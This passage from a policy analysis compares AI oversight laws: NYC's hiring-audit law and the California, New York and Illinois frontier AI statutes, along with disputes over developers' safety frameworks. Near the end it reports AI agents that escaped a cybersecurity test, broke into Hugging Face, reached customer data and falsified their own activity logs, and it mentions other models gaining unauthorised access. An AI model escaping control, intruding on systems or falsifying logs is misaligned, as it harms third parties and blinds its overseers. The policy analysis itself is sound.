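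It is less clear how much of this resulted from the statute itself. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, DCWP chose to wait for complaints, a decision it defended by citing its limited resources.

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, get technical help from another city office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential breaches the Comptroller had found.

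Soon afterwards Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their hiring tools. In October 2026 The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. These changes raise the chance that an employer will be caught. Repeating the students' search would show whether employers now publish more audits.

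### The case for a flawed first attempt

One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly: "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better." The law created paid work for algorithm auditors, some of whom now help clients prepare for other rules, including the EU AI Act. One interviewee said the audits got clients to write down how their systems worked and discuss them. An employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City. The researchers are otherwise critical of the law, but think it is most likely to do good by making employers pause, measure their results and ask whether they need the tool.

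The claim that the law became a template for others is harder to support. In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* still described the law as the first of its kind in the nation. Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms took effect a few months after the city's law, but they do not require independent audits. Several other governments have proposed or adopted audits of algorithms, though that alone doesn't show they copied New York.

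Nobody knows whether the law has reduced bias in hiring. Employers post their reports on their own websites, if at all, so researchers can't easily follow a tool's ratio from year to year, and a ratio can improve just because the auditor used different data. The reports also don't compare the tool with the people who might replace it. An employer that gives up a tool with a ratio of 0.7 may hand the work to a manager whose own ratio would be 0.6. In 2026, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* required a study of how such tools affect employees. To measure the effect on bias, researchers would need figures for human recruiters and results from employers that have never published an audit.

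### What carries over to catastrophic risk

A hiring tool makes thousands of decisions, so an auditor can calculate selection rates from the results. The city's method is of little use for frontier AI, because a disaster that has not happened provides no results to count. The problem of vendors holding the records may matter less for frontier AI, because the developer built the model and has the records itself, though it could still withhold them from an auditor.

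Drafters can reduce the coverage problem. A threshold of 10^26 computing operations leaves much less to interpretation than "substantially assist", even if the developer does the counting. Relying on complaints would probably work even worse than it did in New York, because people at risk from a model don't get a rejection letter that might make them suspect a problem. If a frontier AI law requires an outside audit, its drafters still have to decide what result would count as failure. New York's City Council never did, so an employer could publish evidence of serious bias and still comply fully with Local Law 144.

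## What the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws require

The California legislature's first attempt to regulate frontier AI, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which has no such ban. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy much of its text.

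### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have regulated what developers did as well as what they published. They would have had to write a safety protocol before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Outside auditors would have checked their work, and a new state board would have overseen the regulatory system.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a disaster and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He objected that the bill did not rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He then appointed a group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener used SB 53 to put the group's recommendations into law.

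The July 2025 version of SB 53 was much stricter than the one that passed. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that month, a developer would have had to describe its testing "in specific detail" and state how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. If it released a model that posed a catastrophic risk, it would have had to publish its reasons for doing so. The committee also added annual audits, in which an outside firm would check whether the developer had followed its own protocol. The audits would have started in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow.

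By September, SB 53 no longer required audits. The committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025) lists 13 changes made "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the main duties in the three texts.

| Subject | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 after the July 2025 hearing | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish the reasons for releasing one | Publish a summary of the risk assessment |
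| Shutdown | Keep the ability to shut a model down | Disclose whether that ability exists | No duty |
| Outside checks | Third-party audits | Annual audits from 2030 of compliance with the developer's own protocol | Describe the approach to using third parties |
| Risk from models used inside the company | No use if the risk is unreasonable | Publish the assessments | Send the state confidential summaries |

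The September changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The Attorney General lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the state's Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature each year.

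The redrafting also lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July draft to more than 50. A developer must now "comply with" its framework, whereas the July draft required it only to write, implement and publish one.

### What SB 53 demands, duty by duty

Most of SB 53 requires developers to describe something. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work) from theft. The act doesn't set a maximum level of risk or name a test that a model must pass. In the opening findings, which impose no duties on developers, the legislature observes that safety will partly depend on "due care",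 but those words appear nowhere else in the full text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The laws also regulate developers' conduct. A developer must "implement" and "comply with" the framework it has written. It must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It must not punish certain employees for reporting danger. A developer could meet all of these duties and still release a dangerous model.

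| Duty | Who must do it | Operative words | Least that would comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | "describes how" it "approaches" ten topics | A short document with something general on each topic, which the developer then follows and reviews once a year |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | "publish", with "summaries" from large developers | A web page with seven basic facts, such as the release date and supported languages. Large developers add brief summaries of their risk assessments |
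| Risk from internal use | Large developers | "transmit" a "summary of any assessment" | A short confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | "report any critical safety incident" | A date, a reason and a brief description within 15 days, if the event meets a narrow definition |
| Whistleblowers | All frontier developers | "shall not" prevent disclosure or retaliate | A yearly notice to covered staff and no retaliation. Large developers add an anonymous channel with monthly updates |
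| Redactions | Any developer that removes text | "may make redactions" that are "necessary" | A note on what kind of material is missing and why, and a complete copy kept for five years |

The framework duty gives developers a reason to make vague commitments. According to the committee's analysis, developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so a developer could apparently write that it uses no outside evaluators. If a developer promised outside testing before every release, one missed test would be a violation, but it would be very hard to show that a developer had broken a promise to consider outside testing where appropriate. A developer may also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and no official has to accept the justification.

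A transparency report is due by the time the developer releases the model, so the state has no period to read it and object before release. The report must summarise the assessments the developer carried out under its framework and their results, so there will be little to summarise if the framework calls for little testing. The framework also defines when a change to an existing model is large enough to need a new report.

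Summaries of risk from internal use could be valuable because a model can do harm before its developer releases it, for instance by evading the company's monitoring. The July draft would have made these assessments public. Under the enacted text, developers instead send a summary of "any assessment" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. The act does not specify how thorough an assessment must be.

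The narrower definition of a critical safety incident is the least noticed of the cuts and may be the most harmful. In July the definition covered any theft of a model's weights. The enacted version covers theft of weights, or loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied the weights of a model that could help to make a biological weapon, the developer would have no duty to report it under these provisions until somebody was hurt. One category requires no injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, but only if the behaviour shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer is the first to judge.

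If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the act gives it no power to inspect a developer or demand further documents.

California's whistleblower rules come closest to constraining developers directly. A developer may not use a contract or a threat to stop a covered employee from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for the state to act. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The protection covers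 only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem in another department would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause on civil penalties applies only to large developers.

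### What a broken promise costs in California

The Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which a company at the revenue threshold brings in in less than 18 hours.

The cost inequality shows how little this adds to the incentive to keep an expensive promise. Suppose a developer's framework promises four weeks of outside testing before each release, and every week of delay costs it $5 million. Keeping the promise costs $20 million. The paperwork costs about the same either way, so it drops out, and breaking the promise is cheaper when

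*chance of being faulted × number of violations × $1 million < $20 million.*

If the developer commits a single violation, it saves at least $19 million even if the Attorney General is certain to win the maximum penalty. For honesty to be cheaper, the Attorney General would have to prove more than 20 violations if detection were certain, or more than 80 if the developer had a 25 percent chance of being faulted. The act doesn't explain how to count violations. A developer that skipped its tests and then announced that it had run them might have committed two. Under the $10 million maximum in the earlier draft, three violations would have been enough if detection were certain.

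The developer can also save most of the money lawfully. If it rewrites the framework to promise one week of testing, which would cost $5 million, and publishes a justification, it faces no penalty.

These figures include only the fine. A company could also lose customers and staff if a court found that it had broken its published safety promise, and visibly shortening the promise from four weeks to one could do some of the same damage. A developer that already does the testing for its own reasons spends nothing extra to keep the promise. SB 53 therefore depends much more on how outsiders react to what developers publish than on its penalties. That is reasonable for a disclosure law, but it works only if the published promises are precise enough for somebody to notice when they change.

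### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

New York's bill also started with more requirements. Early drafts of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act included third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators had removed both by the time the bill passed in June 2025.

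The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. They had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. State officials could request a developer's safety protocol and see everything except what federal law required the developer to withhold. Developers had to report the theft of a model's weights if it gave evidence of increased risk, even if no one was injured. The bill also covered some smaller models that developers had trained on the output of a frontier model. Fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the Attorney General could also seek a court order.

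Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after lawmakers had agreed to amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment replaced the original article with one based on California's act. It removed the duty to implement safeguards, the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, the rule on test records, the officials' access to nearly complete protocols and the coverage of smaller models. It also cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

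The dropped duties relied on the vague words "appropriate" and "unreasonable", and the Attorney General might have struggled to prove before any disaster that a particular risk was unreasonable. But the Attorney General could at least have argued that a developer's safeguards were too weak. The replacement does not allow that argument against a developer that writes a weak framework covering the required topics and follows it.

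New York kept or added some requirements that California lacks. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, which leaves less room for generalities than California's "approaches". Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A large developer needs the state's agreement to lengthen the interval between its reports on internal use.

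New York's most important addition is an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, funded by large developers. The office can write rules, and may consider requiring more reporting or publication if that would help safety and transparency. It could therefore ask for more informative documents without new legislation. The clause covers reporting and publication rather than limits on risk, so the office probably couldn't use it to restore the duties that Hochul's amendment removed.

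### The Illinois audit

In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen's February 2026 bill followed California's act closely, including in its plan for a public computing cluster, ILCompute. Representative Daniel Didech's House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, included third-party audits of large frontier developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, includes the audits but not the cluster.

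A developer that already complies with the California and New York laws would find most of the Illinois law familiar. It has California's ten framework topics and whistleblower rules, and New York's 72-hour deadline and fines. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises clients that their existing compliance programmes should need "only modest adjustments", apart from the audit. By the earlier test of what a law adds, Illinois adds little beyond the audit.

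As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside firm every year from 1 January 2028 to audit its compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. Lauren Edelman found that some employers had set up equal opportunity offices without the power to change anything, and a careful auditor might catch the same problem at an AI developer.

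The law addresses several problems that weakened New York City's hiring audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result. The auditor must have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Auditors of hiring tools often struggled to get data, whereas this law requires that the auditor get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including complete versions of documents the developer has published with redactions.

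The audit requirement still has weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the state doesn't license auditors. The law doesn't specify whether an auditing firm that also sells consulting to the developer has a financial interest in the developer. A developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies. These restrictions can protect model weights from theft, but could also make a long technical record difficult to check.

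The larger limitation is that the auditor measures the developer against a framework the developer wrote. Two developers might both test whether their models can help make a biological weapon. One promises a month of trials with outside biologists but manages only three weeks. The other promises that an employee will question the model for an afternoon, and keeps that promise. The auditor would report a deviation at the first company and full compliance at the second. Its recommendations are supposed to concern compliance, so it has no clear mandate to tell the second company that an afternoon is too short.

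A developer can fail this audit, unlike New York City's, and the Attorney General could base a case on a failing result. The audit therefore raises a developer's chance of being faulted. But even if it raised that chance from 5 percent to certainty, the expected fine for a first violation would rise by only $950,000. If a developer would save $20 million by skipping its tests, most of the deterrent would have to come from the prospect of publishing a bad report.

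The developer partly controls how much the public will learn from such a report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must keep the complete report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. Officials who ask for access get the report with the same kinds of redaction. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the complete version.

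The law exempts complete reports "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit. Ordinarily, though, only the developer and its auditor will have seen the whole report. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a failure rather than a trade secret has no simple way to find out.

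### Why the drafters chose disclosure

The experts Newsom appointed after the veto called their approach "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend it in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. (One of the writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services.) They argue that if lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Developers, who have most of the technical expertise, are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check what they report. Legislators can then use what they learn to write later laws.

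Drafters also wanted flexibility. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that lawmakers should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

Another aim was to make voluntary promises binding. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. Requiring publication could raise the others to the same standard, while the duty to comply would stop the major developers from quietly ignoring their own frameworks.

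The need for flexibility is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, since a test written into SB 1047 in 2024 could easily have been obsolete by the time SB 53 took effect. But it can't explain why California dropped the duty of reasonable care and the audits. SB 1047's duty wasn't tied to any particular test, and an audit of a developer's own promises changes whenever the promises do. The committee's own explanation for dropping the audits, that the changes answered opponents' concerns, is more plausible.

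The argument from evidence has a similar difficulty, because cuts that made the law easier to obey also reduced the evidence it would produce. If the law's purpose is to learn about AI risks before a disaster, thefts and losses of control that hurt nobody are among the most useful events to report, and the September changes removed most of them from the reporting duty. Those changes also removed the public assessments of internal use. The enacted text has no equivalent of the July draft's requirement to explain how far outsiders could reproduce a developer's assessments.

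Verification is the weaker part of California's law. The state can read incident reports and summaries, hear from whistleblowers and sue over false statements. But the law doesn't require audits or give the state a right to see complete documents, so the state will often depend on a developer's employees to learn that a statement was false.

Some of the criticism that the laws are too weak comes from people who support them. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" but write that California still needs to improve how it evaluates models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Edly-Allen's law in Illinois went further than California's but doesn't require any particular safeguard either, though she described it in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic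 risks* as putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

Opponents thought even SB 53 required too much. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the last round of cuts. Anthropic, which the law would regulate, supported the bill. It may have expected the law to burden it little, wanted competitors to do what it was already doing, or both.

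The more lasting complaint is about the number of laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe a growing patchwork of state rules, and developers now face deadlines, fees and registration forms that differ by state. These differences look more like a nuisance than a serious obstacle for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, particularly as the three laws share their main definitions. The Illinois audit may be harder to arrange. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify as auditors in the short term, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence the law requires.

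## California's law in its first year: what developers did

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so how much the law demands of a company depends largely on how much the company has promised. By the end of 2025, twelve AI companies had published frameworks. The major American developers among them had pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to maintain a framework and follow it.

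### What the frameworks commit developers to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve documents for SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

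They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its competitors on every criterion. If one company scored 60 percent for audits and zero for risk limits, and another scored the reverse, each would average 30 percent, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 60. For the real frameworks, this combined score was 54 percent, three times the median score.

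| Part of the framework | What it covers | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | Safeguards against theft, misuse and loss of control | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | Finding out what could go wrong | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | Setting an acceptable level of risk and measuring against it | 17% | 39% |

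The gap is widest for governance, where companies could adopt practices from other industries without waiting for new science. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Safeguards against losing control of a model were especially weak, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

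Most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Commitments worded this way are hard to break, which matters more now that SB 53 makes frameworks enforceable. The companies wrote the frameworks before the law took effect, so the law did not cause the vague wording, but it does little to discourage it.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, checking whether each commitment was present but not how good it was. A careful company with a thin document would therefore score badly, and any company could raise its score by writing more and changing nothing else. The scoring involved judgement, and the criteria follow an ideal framework that some of the same researchers had helped to design. The researchers also accept that low scores may be natural in an industry this young. The 54 percent is best read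 as evidence that companies could promise more, since each practice behind it already appeared in at least one company's framework.

The later International AI Safety Report 2026 drew on more than 100 experts from 30 countries. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it found that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain and that outsiders had done little to check whether companies complied with them. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies and brought several of the complaints that follow.

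### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that differed from legal requirements. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the voluntary policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause development if safeguards were not ready.

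*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reviews the changes to the voluntary policy. The table compares these changes with the compliance framework, as Anthropic and Gallagher describe it.

| Subject | Compliance framework | Voluntary policy before February 2026 | Voluntary policy, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status under SB 53 | The framework Anthropic must follow | Voluntary | Voluntary |
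| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and automated AI research, with cyberattacks under assessment | Chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage and automated AI research |
| Safeguards | Explains an approach but attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers, according to Gallagher | Required safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, though the higher ones were never clearly defined | Keeps existing protections whatever competitors do, and recommends stronger ones to the whole industry |
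| Theft of model weights | Describes how Anthropic protects them | Promised protection against hostile states at a future level | Recommends that protection to the whole industry |

The compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, including cyberattacks and nuclear threats, but Gallagher says it commits the developer to less on each.

Anthropic gave two reasons for changing the voluntary policy. The first was that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy had created a bad incentive, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did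 not think the company had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

Gallagher sees the two documents as a way to keep the detailed promises out of the law's reach. She predicts that if the company with the strongest reputation for safety complies by committing to as little as possible, the others will follow. Williams and Freund also disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They preferred that Anthropic be honest about its limits rather than make a promise it would not keep, and they had already doubted that it would ever pause. The old promise let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

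Making the voluntary policy binding would probably not have saved the commitment to pause, because SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes a justification, and Anthropic published its reasons anyway. Keeping the policy separate from the compliance framework matters more between revisions. For example, version 3.0 of the policy promises a public Risk Report every three to six months that assesses overall risk and gives the reasons for continuing development. Missing a report would not in itself violate Anthropic's compliance framework, so the Attorney General could not fine the company on that ground. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk could still be illegal in either document.

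Developers have a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary policy beside a legal one. Version 3.0 came with a list of safety goals that Anthropic called "ambitious but achievable" and said were not hard commitments. If the goals had been legally binding, a lawyer would probably have cut the list to what the company was certain to achieve. The change weakened Anthropic's promises about future models, but the company kept its existing safeguards, so the change does not show that it had become less careful with current ones.

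### A disputed sentence in OpenAI's framework

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

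OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, says in a note that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any model rated High for cybersecurity needed these safeguards before OpenAI used it internally. OpenAI had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for extended periods. It promised to clarify this in later versions of the framework.

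An OpenAI spokesperson denied any breach of SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The spokesperson said that the model had completed OpenAI's full testing process and that neither indirect tests nor the judgement of the company's experts had shown long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The researcher Steven Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed.

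Even on OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards were required depended on the model's long-range autonomy, and the company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. OpenAI was also unsure whether the model deserved a High rating for cybersecurity, but there it gave the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule the capability out. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, the safeguards would have been required on either reading.

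OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, and thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to work against its developer. But the monitoring reviewed this use after it had happened. OpenAI conceded that, if the framework's standard for internal use had applied, the monitoring would not have prevented harm well enough to meet it.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not say whether it was investigating. SB 53 has no procedure for settling a framework's meaning before a model is released, so the company's interpretation stands unless the Attorney General persuades a court otherwise. There is also confusion about whether the framework is legally binding. Nolan's February article treats OpenAI's commitments as binding under California law, while her July article calls the same framework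 voluntary.

OpenAI was open to this accusation because its framework was fairly specific. A company that had promised only to adopt safeguards where appropriate could not have faced the same complaint. OpenAI said it would state the narrower meaning explicitly, which would make similar complaints harder to bring in the future.

### Google, xAI and the tests that did not apply

Google's dispute was over whether it had released a new model or only a new way of running an old one. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning problems. The update scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

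The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety documentation for the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

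If she is right, Google spent seven days answering questions about one model with a document about another, much as Boeing's safety assessment described an earlier version of MCAS. Her inference is plausible but rests mainly on the timing. Google said that it did run more evaluations. If so, the problem is that the public lacked the results, not that nobody had done the work. A better score on abstract puzzles doesn't prove that a model is more dangerous, but Google's own standard was a material increase in performance, and a score that more than doubled seems to meet it.

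xAI had set itself a much clearer limit. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI explained that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher objects that a model which carries out tasks on a computer may pose a greater risk of loss of control than one which only talks.

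The release came four months before SB 53 took effect, so it could not have broken the law. It does show that a precise limit does little to constrain a company that also decides which models the limit covers. The limit still had some value, because anyone could compare 71.9 with 50 and ask xAI for an explanation. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit. That score is consistent with xAI having made the model somewhat more honest to meet the limit, but xAI may instead have tuned it to the test.

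### The Hugging Face incident and the reporting threshold

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. They broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, in an attack lasting about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened.

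SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The act defines four kinds of incident. One is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", as worded in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody reported a death or an injury.

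| Kind of incident | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, model weights that results in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, since the damage was far below 50 serious casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Control was lost, but with no reported death or injury |
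| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes the danger of a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user," according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The attack was this kind of event but did too little damage to qualify. The injury requirement that legislators added in September 2025 was enough to exclude it from the third category.

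Whether the fourth category applies is less clear than Snow's answer suggests. Snow spoke before an independent report, released later in August, found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. OpenAI was running a test at the time, but it was a test of hacking ability, so one can argue that it was not "designed to elicit" deception. The remaining question would be whether the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the developer judges first.

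The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI developers to report every security lapse. That is sensible, since an office that receives many reports of minor faults could miss a serious one, but a threshold could exclude routine faults and still include hundreds of agents attacking another company. Newsom's office replied to critics that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

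The public probably lost little from the missing report on this one attack, since the report could have been very brief. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, published a longer account in August and let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. The researchers' access had limits that a legal duty might have removed. They could examine only an 18-day period, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards or response had been adequate.

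The duty would have mattered more for incidents that OpenAI did not announce. According to California's Attorney General, the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Many of the others may have been trivial, but under the current definition OpenAI decides whether they were before the state hears of them. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

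Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark is better evidence of how little the state knows than of what companies have done. The reporting threshold is so high that an office that receives no incident reports can't tell whether nothing reportable has happened or a company has withheld something. Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but that bill would at least have required outside audits and reasonable care whether or not anybody had been hurt.

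The incident also revived the argument over OpenAI's framework. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, several experts argued that the models had reached "Critical", the highest rating, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not address that directly but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the critics. He conceded that the definition left room for dispute, because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the agents might not have exploited the most severe kind. He had a stronger case in February's dispute. OpenAI had excused GPT-5.3-Codex from the extra safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy, but the new models had operated on their own for days.

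### A lawsuit under older laws

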